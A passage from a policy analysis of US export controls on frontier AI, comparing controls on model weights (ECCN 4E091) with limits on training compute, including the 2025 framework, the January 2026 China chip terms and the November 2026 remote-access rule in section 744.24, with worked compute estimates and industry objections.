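The country quota therefore made a run of 10^26 operations difficult to arrange but did not prevent it. A single developer would have needed every chip in the quota for two months, in a cluster built for training, while universities, banks and other buyers in the country competed for the same chips. With half the quota, the run would have taken about four months.

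CSIS understands the framework as an attempt to keep these countries at least a generation behind a frontier of 10^26 operations. The figures make more sense if the frontier moves, as BIS assumed it would. They do not support this reading if it stays at 10^26. The company quota tripled between early 2025 and early 2026. If these quotas were a year behind the frontier, BIS thought that the most advanced models needed a cluster of about 1.9 billion TPP in early 2025, or 2.4 times the country quota, and would need about 5.1 billion in early 2026, or 6.4 times the quota. BIS said that the quotas would let countries develop models "short of the frontier", and a model trained with 10^26 operations might well have fit that description by the time a country had filled its quota.

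The weights control mattered most for models that could be trained within the chip quotas but were covered by ECCN 4E091. BIS did not extend the training condition on approved operators to companies that bought chips under ordinary licenses, although it could have added such a condition to individual licenses. If a Brazilian developer gathered enough of these chips to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the weights control was the framework's main remaining restriction, and it did not cover selling access to the model over the internet.

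The quota itself was the main obstacle to much larger runs, because a run of 10^27 operations would have used all the chips in a country's quota for about 19 months. American developers faced no chip quota in the United States, so the control on weights was the framework's only general restriction on the models they trained there for themselves.

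## The case for limiting training, and the forms it has taken

A control on weights aims to restrict who can obtain a model after it has been trained, but doesn't limit the training itself. Researchers in compute governance, the study of how governments can steer AI through the supply of computing power, want governments to be able to act earlier, while the model is still being trained. US policy has moved in that direction since 2024, but it has never gone as far as the boldest proposals, which would ban large training runs everywhere.

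### Why act before the weights exist

In February 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the general case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large data center is hard to hide, its owner can turn a customer away, and officials can count its chips. Data and training methods are harder to control because people can copy them easily. Sastry and colleagues do not call for a general ban on large training runs, and they warn that badly designed limits could harm privacy and concentrate power.

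A frontier training run is much harder to hide than the finished model. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes 514 million TPP (total processing performance), or roughly 32,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need about 23 megawatts for three months. Somebody has to sell the chips, house them and supply the electricity. A finished model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

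A training limit also has to hold for less time than a weights control. Once a run ends, a government that relies on a weights control has to protect every copy of the file for as long as the model is worth stealing, and BIS accepted in 2025 that one leak could be permanent. A training limit has to hold only for the weeks or months of the run, and if it does, there is no file for a hacker or a dishonest employee to take. Stopping a run late achieves less, because developers save the weights at intervals to avoid losing the whole run to a hardware failure. If a run is stopped after two months, the developer still has a model with about two months of training.

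The strength of this argument depends on whom the limit binds. If nobody may train a model above a certain size, no weights of that size exist anywhere. If the limit binds only Chinese companies, American developers go on producing weights that a Chinese agency might steal, so the limit denies the Chinese government only the models that Chinese companies would have trained. American export policy has only ever pursued this narrower aim.

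A training limit also covers models that developers intend to publish. A developer could escape ECCN 4E091 by publishing a model's weights. But training takes the same chips whether or not the developer plans to publish the model, so a limit on chips or training runs applies before the developer makes that choice.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that a cloud company can decide how much computing each customer gets and cut a customer off at any time, while an exporter cannot get back a chip it has shipped. They proposed that the US government make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do, partly to close gaps in the chip controls.

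All of these approaches share a weakness, because governments care about what a model can do, and the number of operations used to train it is only a rough guide to that. As training methods improve, developers get a better model from the same computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. Regulators can lower the limit to compensate, but each reduction brings in more companies whose work has nothing to do with the frontier.

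### Three ways to write a limit

A flat ban forbids any developer from conducting a training run above a set number of operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development, published a detailed version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. The treaty would restrict American developers as much as Chinese ones, so it does not suit a policy meant to keep the United States ahead.

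No flat ban on large training runs has become US law. Lawmakers have instead used the number of operations used in training to decide which models or developers carry extra safety duties. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, and neither law forbids training above it.

A customer-based ban leaves large training runs legal but stops suppliers from training models for particular clients. BIS wrote such bans into the 2025 framework as conditions on companies that received chips on easy terms. To comply, a supplier has to know who the client really is and whether the client is training a model, running one or doing something else.

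The last option is to cap computing power without mentioning training runs. A developer with too few chips cannot complete a very large run in a useful time. The supplier has to know how much computing the client gets, but not what the client does with it. The cap therefore restricts every kind of work that uses the same chips.

| Form of limit | Example | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban above a number of operations | Draft treaty of November 2025 | Proposed only |
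| Ban on training for certain customers | Conditions on chip recipients in the 2025 framework | Issued, never enforced |
| Ban on training for certain customers | BIS guidance of May 2025 | A reading of end-use controls that were already law |
| Cap on computing | Country quotas in the 2025 framework | Issued, never enforced |
| Cap on computing | Section 744.24 of the export regulations | In force since November 19, 2026 |

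### The 2024 plan to report foreign runs

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) took the first US step toward overseeing foreign customers' training by proposing new duties for American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), or computing rented over the internet. Most of the proposal concerned identifying customers, and none of it would have limited training. A provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign owner behind an account, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

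The same duties would have applied to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. If evidence showed that a reseller had failed to keep up its identity checks, the American provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The department considered asking for national identity numbers but dropped the idea as too burdensome.

The part on AI would have made providers and their resellers report certain training runs to the government. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*, a report would have been due when a transaction for a foreign person "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model. Because of the word "could", a foreign client that reserved enough chips for such a run might have triggered a report before it trained anything, though it could still have gone ahead with the run.

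Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had directed the department to write these reporting rules. The order provisionally defined a large model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a single-site cluster with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or 1.6 billion TPP at 16-bit precision.

The plan covered only American cloud companies and firms reselling their services, so a Malaysian company that bought its own chips and rented them to a Beijing developer would not have had to report anything. Later policy tried to fill this gap.

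Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024) explains that the proposal created no immediate obligations and only invited comments, due by April 29, 2024. In a March 2025 notice, President Trump (2025) listed Executive Order 14110, the basis for the run reports, as revoked. He also continued the national emergency behind the earlier Executive Order 13984, the basis for the identity checks. The government therefore still had grounds to ask who a cloud customer is, but no longer had an order telling it to ask about that customer's training runs.

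### The May 2025 guidance

BIS had created a legal obstacle for itself. In January 2009, it issued an opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that a data center could therefore give a customer remote use of chips even where shipping the same chips to that customer would have required a license.

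One proposed remedy was the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Representative Mike Lawler introduced in 2025 to change the statute so that BIS could license remote access directly. BIS itself used its existing powers to regulate the chips and the people around them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a policy statement on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the 2025 framework. In the statement, it identified three activities that might need a license because they could help train models for parties headquartered in China or another country of concern: selling chips to a foreign data center, changing the use or user of chips that a data center already owned, and work by Americans. For example, an American engineer in Singapore who helps a Chinese client set up its training run might need a license even if no chip is transferred.

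The knowledge requirement kept these warnings narrow. Few suppliers of a company that makes chatbots or coding assistants would know that its models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS probably limited the warnings to these uses because its existing end-use controls already covered them, so it didn't need a new rule.

BIS also warned that it could place a foreign company on the Entity List, its list of parties that need a license to receive American goods, for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule. A Malaysian operator, for example, could lose its supply of chips this way.

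The statement covers only training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes a broader BIS warning that spring against letting American chips be used to train Chinese models or for inference (running a finished model).

### The terms for selling chips to China in January 2026

Eight months later, in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that made it easier to sell chips to China. It applies to Nvidia's H200 and other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. To get case-by-case review of a license application, an exporter must list every intended remote user located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these places count too.

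The exporter also has to describe how the buyer will check its customers, and confirm that no military or military-intelligence user will get remote access to the chips. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter also has to verify commitments that neither the buyer nor any cloud customer will give these prohibited users remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips or, without BIS's agreement, transfer weights trained on them to an end user that the license application did not disclose.

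With that last commitment, BIS brought back a limited control on model weights, eight months after it stopped enforcing the broader one. The new control depends on which chips were used to train the model, regardless of the number of training operations. Unlike ECCN 4E091, it has no exception for published weights. Read literally, it would bar a Chinese developer from publishing a model it trained on rented H200s, because publishing would give the weights to people the exporter had not disclosed.

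The ban on remote access to trained algorithms also goes beyond the 2025 framework. Under the January 2026 terms, a Chinese cloud company cannot let a military user send requests to a model trained on these chips, even if that user never has direct access to the chips or the weights.

The rule also caps the combined TPP of each chip model sold to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. This keeps China's supply in proportion to America's but doesn't limit any one company, so a single Chinese developer could use its whole share for one training run.

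None of this covered data centers in third countries. BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips going to a Chinese company's own sites abroad, but a company that wanted more computing power than it could get in China could still rent it in Malaysia.

### How section 744.24 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with its November 2026 rule, which also deleted ECCN 4E091. According to the BIS press release, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department directed the work on the rule and wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, before the public had commented. Morrison Foerster gives January 19, 2027 as the comment deadline.

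Section 744.24, the part on remote access, requires a license to send advanced chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology to any data center abroad that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies from countries of concern. The earlier example of the Malaysian operator, now with a Beijing developer as its client, shows how the parts work together.

The exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the operator will supply computing above the threshold to such a company. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. In May 2025 the exporter could have shipped the chips if it believed the Beijing developer made office software. Since November 2026, knowing where the developer is headquartered and the volume of computing is enough to require a license, even if the exporter knows nothing about weapons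 or military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters, foundries and data centers to research who owns their customers, including who controls them indirectly.

BIS uses the same headquarters test as for chip shipments, so a Beijing developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It cannot use a reseller either, because BIS covers indirect access. The rule does not cover a French company's office in Shanghai, or a startup that Chinese citizens founded in Singapore, as long as the startup has no parent company from a country of concern.

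The license requirement applies when an operator supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to customers from countries of concern. The operator may own far more, as long as others use the rest. BIS's preamble refers to supplying "an entity" from such a country, while Morrison Foerster's summary uses "companies". The difference could matter to an operator with ten Chinese clients that each use 2,000,000 TPP, because it would exceed the threshold if it had to add them together.

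According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one client's chips between two buildings that it runs as a unit. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. Ten unlinked data centers, each renting 10,000,000 TPP to the Beijing developer, would apparently stay below the threshold. The developer could not easily train one model across them without linking them, but it could train ten smaller models.

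The license requirement also covers later changes of use. If the operator bought its chips in 2025 to serve Malaysian banks and in 2027 wants to rent most of them to the Beijing developer, it needs a license first, even though no chip moves. The same applies to someone who bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Building American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement either. Export law often ignores a small share of American content in a foreign product, but BIS does not allow that here.

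No license is needed for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception is commercially important because China's large retail and social media companies run such systems for users around the world. It also brings back a problem that a cap on computing was supposed to avoid. An operator can count the chips a client rents without looking at the client's work, but to rely on the exception it has to know that the client is using them for a recommender system and not to train a language model.

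BIS will review license applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial it applied in January 2026 to chips bound for a Chinese company's own site in Malaysia. If that presumption still applies, the Beijing developer has a better chance of renting chips in Malaysia than of owning them there, although it could train the same model either way.

An operator that was already supplying more than the threshold before the rule appeared has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue. Otherwise, it may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about these arrangements "contestable". Operators who signed contracts while BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions stood could argue that they were following its advice.

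The same rule separately requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. In Malaysia, section 744.24 therefore adds the most restriction for American-owned data centers and for chips that arrived before the license requirement. In Japan or Germany, where the 2025 framework's worldwide license requirement no longer applies, section 744.24 is the main restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies.

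The BIS rule probably does not cover data centers in the United States, since BIS describes its target as overseas data centers, and an American company that buys chips for domestic use exports nothing. If so, a Chinese company that rents computing power in the United States would face fewer restrictions than one that rents it in Malaysia, unless another rule applies.

### What 12,000,000 TPP is worth

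To see how large a run fits under the threshold, assume as before that the developer trains with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization:

peak rate = 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

actual rate = 0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

operations in 90 days = 3 × 10^17 × 7,776,000 = about 2.3 × 10^24

time for 10^26 operations = 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or 10.6 years

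With 8-bit numbers, the developer could complete up to 4.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and might need only a little over five years to reach 10^26. Nobody would start a run that long, because better chips and methods would make it obsolete before it finished, so the cap effectively bans training any model in the old 4E091 class.

The threshold amounts to a small number of chips, about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so 760 of them would cost $19 million. Under the 2025 framework, a company outside the countries of concern could have bought more than twice this much computing power every year without a license. The cluster in Biden's executive order was 133 times as large as the threshold.

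DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, gives a sense of what lies near the line. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula in the 2025 framework, that comes to:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = about 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same peak computing rate. Together they come to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. If DeepSeek had rented such a cluster in Malaysia under the present rule, the operator would have needed a license from BIS. But DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours in total, which 760 chips could have supplied in about five months without anyone needing a license.

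Under the threshold, a patient developer can still train a model that would have been among the best openly published ones two years ago. Any much larger or faster training run is blocked, or at least sent to BIS for review. Comparing DeepSeek's two months with the five months under the cap understates the effect, because developers train many trial versions before the final one and would learn more slowly if each attempt took five months.

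A threshold aimed only at frontier training could have been much higher. The chips for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations come to 43 times the limit that BIS chose. One reason to go lower is that BIS also wanted to restrict the running of models. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, that is 7.4 × 10^10 operations. If the chips reach only 10% of their peak rate, a plausible figure for this kind of work, a cluster at the threshold produces:

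(0.1 × 7.5 × 10^17) ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) = about a million tokens per second

That is enough to serve many people, or to keep thousands of AI agents working at once. A Chinese company with a popular chatbot could reach the threshold abroad by serving its foreign customers, without training anything.

The low threshold also covers businesses that have little to do with advanced language models. A Chinese carmaker's German subsidiary would exceed it by renting 1,000 H100s to improve driver-assistance software, as would a Chinese drug company using the same number in Japan to search for new compounds. BIS exempted only recommender systems, so these companies' chip suppliers have to apply for licenses and wait. The projects might require a modest total number of operations, but the threshold in section 744.24 depends on how many chips are available to the customer, regardless of how long the customer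 uses them.

Under this trade rule, a developer renting chips up to the threshold would pass 10^24 operations after 39 days, which happens to be about the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban all training. Their treaty would ban such runs for everyone, whereas BIS can license a Chinese customer to rent ten times the threshold, or refuse to let it rent even one chip above it. Because the threshold is so low and BIS reviews applications above it case by case, the size of the runs that Chinese companies can carry out abroad will depend largely on BIS's decisions.

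## What each control denies foreign parties, and what it costs

Since November 2026, a data-center operator in Malaysia has needed a US license to rent a Beijing developer enough American chips for a large training run. The rule that imposed this requirement also deleted ECCN 4E091, so an American developer no longer needs a license under that entry to send the Beijing developer the finished weights of an American model. This makes sense if the government worries more about a foreign company being able to make models than about it having an American one. BIS had tried to restrict both in January 2025.

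### Using an American model or making one

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need the computing power to train it. Suppose an American developer trains a model with a trillion weights, using 2 × 10^26 operations. On the earlier assumptions, a rival would need about 65,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to match that run. Someone who obtains the two-terabyte weights file can run the model on 32 H100s, which have 2,560 gigabytes of memory in total (80 gigabytes each).

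Those 32 chips have a total of about 506,000 TPP, or 4% of the threshold in section 744.24. If they reach 10% of their peak rate and the model uses all its weights for every token, they produce about 1,600 tokens per second. A small group of hackers could do a lot with that, but a government that wanted to use the model across its army and intelligence services would need many more chips.

The choice of control depends partly on whom the government fears. A weights control addresses the danger from a terrorist group, which could not train a frontier model but might use a single copy for years, even after better models appear. A limit on training matters more against a rival state, which can pay for training runs and whose engineers learn from training one model how to train the next. A copied model soon falls behind when developers replace their best models within months.

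In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The dangers it lists include better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These dangers come from the use of finished models, whoever trained them, so they justify controlling weights about as well as they justify limiting computing power.

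The 2025 framework was also partly about who develops models and where. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes it as an attempt to use American and allied companies' lead in computing power to make companies and research institutes develop their models in places that the United States and a few partners could watch closely. Glueck (2025), an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle and one of the framework's harshest critics in industry, accepted part of this aim. He wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the United States must control the development abroad of frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence.

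Neither control stops a foreign customer from using an American model over the internet. Blocking that access would take an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

### Four cases

This section considers each control on its own, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The weights control works like ECCN 4E091 without the rest of the 2025 framework. It covers closed weights, including those that foreign developers train on American chips, and allows most transfers to companies from partner countries without an application. The training limit has two versions. One applies only to companies from countries of concern, as current policy does, and the other applies to every developer, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would.

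Each model in the table takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and no published model is advanced enough to trigger the open-model exemption.

| Case | Weights control | Training limit on companies from countries of concern | Training limit on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia to train its own closed model | It can train the model and use it from China, but needs a license to copy the weights there | It cannot train the model | It cannot train the model |
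| An Indian company wants an American model's weights on its own servers | The developer needs a license, which BIS will probably refuse | The developer can send the weights | The model does not exist |
| A French laboratory trains a model for open release | It can train and publish the model | It can train and publish the model | It cannot train the model |
| A thief wants an American developer's weights | There are fewer copies abroad, under better guard, but no change in the United States | The weights are as exposed as before, and worth more to a Chinese buyer | There are no weights above the limit to steal |

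The Indian company does worse under the weights control than the Chinese one. BIS presumes that the Indian company should not have the weights, even though it has no hostile purpose. The Chinese company lacks custody of the model it has trained. The Malaysian operator could cut off its access, and the company could not lawfully move the model to a military network not connected to the internet. These limits would handicap an army, but they matter much less to a company selling a chatbot.

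Singapore may have a case similar to the Malaysian one. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the data-center company Megaspeed International is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. A control on weights would not have prevented such sales.

The Indian company can still buy access to the American model over the internet, but that may not be enough for a bank or a national health service that has to keep its data on its own premises. Glueck mentioned both kinds of customer when he asked how the 2025 framework would treat cloud equipment inside a client's building, and controls on weights raise the same difficulty. A training limit aimed at Chinese companies does not affect the Indian company.

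The French laboratory's model reaches everybody, including the Chinese company, unless the training limit applies to everyone. Under the weights control, the laboratory would need a US license only for transfers before publication, such as sending the model to a university in Singapore for testing.

A limit on everyone's training gives the strictest result in every row of the table, but only by preventing the American model too.

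A weights control works against theft only indirectly, because thieves ignore license requirements. It keeps copies away from foreign companies that might guard them badly, and it sets security conditions for many of the sites abroad that do store them. ECCN 4E091 set no security standard for servers in the United States, where a thief could steal the same weights. A training limit on Chinese companies leaves the weights equally exposed and gives companies that cannot train a model more reason to steal one. This is an argument for having both controls, although it assumes that a weights control makes theft noticeably harder.

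### Who pays

BIS never enforced the weights control, so there are no lost sales to count. It would have affected the few developers that train models with 10^26 operations or more. Outside the partner countries, they would have lost customers that insisted on holding the weights themselves. They would also have had to bring their own foreign sites up to BIS's security standard.

A weights control also makes foreign customers more dependent on the developer and on Washington. A customer with the weights on its own servers can keep working if US policy changes, while one with an online account can lose access overnight. The June 2026 order made this risk concrete. The following month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained to Fortune (2026) about how the government had restricted two of the most advanced models. He called the result regulation without transparent or complete rules and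 said businesses could not plan. The dependence gives the US government useful leverage, but it also gives customers a reason to pay for a domestic model, and a weights control does not prevent an Indian company from training one.

A training limit mainly burdens chip makers and the operators of data centers abroad, who lose Chinese clients or have to wait for licenses. It also puts pressure on host governments, because BIS says in the November 2026 rule that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and will consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. A Malaysian official could fairly object that the United States is threatening Malaysia's trade over what Malaysian companies do with equipment they own.

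In Malaysia and four other countries, the same rule exempts American-owned operators from a license that local operators need. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) welcomes the exemption for favoring American firms over foreign competitors, but local competitors are unlikely to see it as a security measure.

Controls on chip shipments already give China a reason to invest in its own chips, and a limit on training runs strengthens that reason by removing the alternative of renting chips.

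### Objections to the 2025 framework

Companies began to protest before BIS published the framework. On January 5, 2025, Glueck wrote that a draft would regulate nearly all commercial cloud computing in the world for the first time. He predicted that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% and hand that market to China, but he did not show how he arrived at the figure.

Glueck's more specific complaints concern cloud companies. To get approval as a trusted operator, a company would have to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, which involves annual outside audits and special staffing rules. Thousands of commercial data centers do not meet the standard, and he saw no reason why a site serving retailers or insurers should. He also thought the exception for small chip orders was too small to be useful. Under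 the published rule, a company could use the exception to buy about 1,700 H100s a year, which is plenty for a hospital but very little for a cloud provider.

Glueck wanted BIS to focus on data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips, find out who controls them and who their customers are, and regulate those sites. He argued that they use too much power to be hidden. His proposal is closer to a limit on large training runs than to a control on weights.

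Nvidia called the framework a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret. Its vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, wrote that the rule would do nothing for security because it controlled technology already found in gaming computers. He exaggerated the rule's reach, since its quotas applied to the top class of data-center chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represent makers of chips and of chip-making tools, also wrote to President Biden, according to Virtualization Review (2025). Another trade group, whose members include Amazon, Google, Intel and Microsoft, feared the rule would disrupt supply chains and alienate partners, according to heise online's *New export restrictions*.

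Smith made the diplomatic argument in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* in February 2025. He wrote that customers in countries with chip quotas worried about getting enough American technology for their economies to grow. Such countries would look elsewhere, which in practice meant China. The examples GeekWire quotes from his post include NATO members Poland and Greece, as well as Switzerland, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Smith compared the danger to China's spread of its 5G mobile technology. He also claimed, according to Semafor (2025), that Beijing was already using the rules to tell countries they could not rely on the United States.

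The Biden administration replied that the framework would help exports to trusted buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its official abstract that it had added license exceptions and updated its data center approval program to make such exports easier. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy took account of allies' desire to share in AI's benefits and would not stifle innovation.

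This reply addresses the concern about quantities better than the one about status. A country might have had enough chips for its needs, especially if BIS doubled its quota, but its government would still have known that Washington trusted it less than its neighbors. The prediction that customers would turn to China is harder to judge because it depends on Chinese manufacturers having enough good chips to spare, which Glueck doesn't estimate. BIS stopped enforcement before anyone could test the prediction. The companies making these predictions also sold the chips and cloud services that BIS wanted to restrict.

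Very little of the campaign against the framework was about weights, and neither Glueck's post nor Nvidia's statement mentions them. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about the cost of ECCN 4E091, though it is good evidence that industry disliked worldwide chip licensing.

### The case for neither control

Some critics think both controls aim at the wrong thing. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that AI now resembles malware more than uranium because it is hard to contain, easy to adapt, and most damaging where people use it. In the paper's view, as capable models spread and developers get better at combining models and tools, denying an adversary computing power comes to matter less than whether deployed systems can withstand misuse. The center would focus policy on cloud services, programming interfaces, identity checks and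 monitoring, much as banks deal with fraud, and encourage the open release of defensive tools.

At best, either control delays a determined state. Hospitals, power companies and banks will need defenses against AI-assisted attacks whether the delay lasts one year or five, so the money and official attention devoted to licensing might do more good if they went to those defenses. Controls can also leave the United States with less information about how foreign companies use AI. A foreign company that uses an American model through an American service leaves records, and the developer can close its account if it does something dangerous. If the controls drive that company to a Chinese supplier, the developer loses both the records and the power to intervene. The center adds that appeals to national security can protect established companies from competition.

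Defenders of the controls can answer that monitoring works only on systems whose operators cooperate. A Chinese military laboratory running its own model will not report what it does, nor will a criminal group running stolen weights on 32 chips. The group could also remove the model's safeguards. The delay that controls cause also has some value, as BIS argued in 2025, because it gives people time to build defenses.

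The comparison with malware also suits weights better than chips. A weights file can be copied endlessly, as malware can, but advanced chips are scarce and expensive, and only a few factories can make them. In this respect they are closer to enriched uranium. The center's argument therefore weakens the case for controlling weights more than the case for limiting computing, at least while China cannot make enough comparable chips. Its advice on defenses remains good under any export policy, because neither control covers people who misuse a model they are allowed to use.

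### How the weights control ended

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that BIS would not enforce the framework and called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version of the announcement it wrote that it had "initiated" one. The text of ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations despite the announcement.

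For a while, it was unclear how much of the framework BIS would rescind. According to the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS intended to rescind "portions" of it and issue a more streamlined replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agenda, reports that a draft final rule reached the White House for review on February 26, 2026.

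Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the Commerce Department could suspend a rule by press release. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect so that Congress can overturn it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, concludes that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

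Commerce had argued that the announcement was only the start of a longer process, and that agencies are free to decide how they use their enforcement staff. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was too early to review, but it rejected both arguments as applied to the decision not to enforce. Commerce had given its staff a definite instruction that applied to every company, with no further step pending. In earlier cases where GAO had left enforcement choices alone, people's legal duties had stayed the same, whereas Commerce was acting as if the duties no longer existed. Commerce had also said that its policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO took as confirmation that the policy affected more than the department's internal operations.

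GAO advises Congress and could not make BIS enforce the framework, but its decision left exporters facing legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the framework remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case for an export violation. A developer that had sent controlled weights to an Indian company in the summer of 2025 had in theory broken the law, though it could have argued that it relied on the government's own press release. Pillsbury advised exporters of chips and covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the framework.

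BIS formally ended the control on model weights on November 19, 2026. It deleted ECCN 4E091, License Exception AIA and the provisions that had supported the ECCN, which Gayed lists as the foreign direct product rule for weights, the license requirement, the definition of model weights and the red flag about training models for foreign-owned clients.

BIS gave reasons for abandoning the framework as a whole, but did not single out weights in its main public statements. In the summary of the November rule, BIS says that the framework was never enforced and that the changes formalize the May 2025 announcement. The BIS press release concerns remote access to chips and does not mention weights. BIS most likely dropped the weights control because it was abandoning the chip licensing system around it. Morrison Foerster notes that the 2025 decision came amid protests from industry and US partners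 and allies over the framework's impact.

Another possible reason is that the administration wants American technology adopted around the world. BIS repeats this goal in the press release, and a presumption of denial for most foreign companies would hinder it. BIS does not seem to have rejected controls on weights in principle. In January 2026, ten months before it deleted ECCN 4E091, it made a limit on transferring weights one of the conditions for selling chips to Chinese cloud companies.

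## Can a control on weights be enforced?

No exporter ever had to comply with ECCN 4E091, so there are no audits or prosecutions to judge it by. The evidence on enforcement comes from how developers store weights, how outsiders steal or imitate models, and a dispute in June 2026, when the Commerce Department tried to block foreigners' access to two finished models.

### A short list of companies

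Chip makers sell to thousands of buyers, many of whom buy through resellers, but only a few American companies train frontier models, and BIS knows who they are. These companies also have a commercial reason to keep their weights private, since a rival that obtained them could sell the same service without paying for the training run.

That is probably enough for lawful transfers. Suppose an American developer wants to put a copy of its best model on an Indian bank's servers. The deal involves lawyers, a contract and an invoice, and both companies have a lot to lose from an export violation. The developer would apply for the license or drop the plan. Anthropic's response to the June order suggests that large developers obey quickly. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. and, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had switched off both models for every user by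 midnight.

R Street argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because enforcement relies on tracking goods by serial number. An official can count the chips in a Malaysian data center, but would learn very little from counting weights files, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The argument is overstated for lawful transfers, since companies record these whether or not the item is physical. But it is right about theft, which BIS can reduce only by making whoever holds the weights guard them better.

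Developers may not guard weights as well as the government would like. A developer whose weights are stolen loses sales, but it does not pay for the damage when someone uses them in a cyberattack, and strict security slows its own researchers. Weights may also be stored in more places than there are developers. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

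### How fast a model can leave

Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, and a 10-gigabit network link, which is ordinary equipment in a data center:

file size = 10^12 weights × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte

link speed = 10^10 bits per second ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^9 bytes per second

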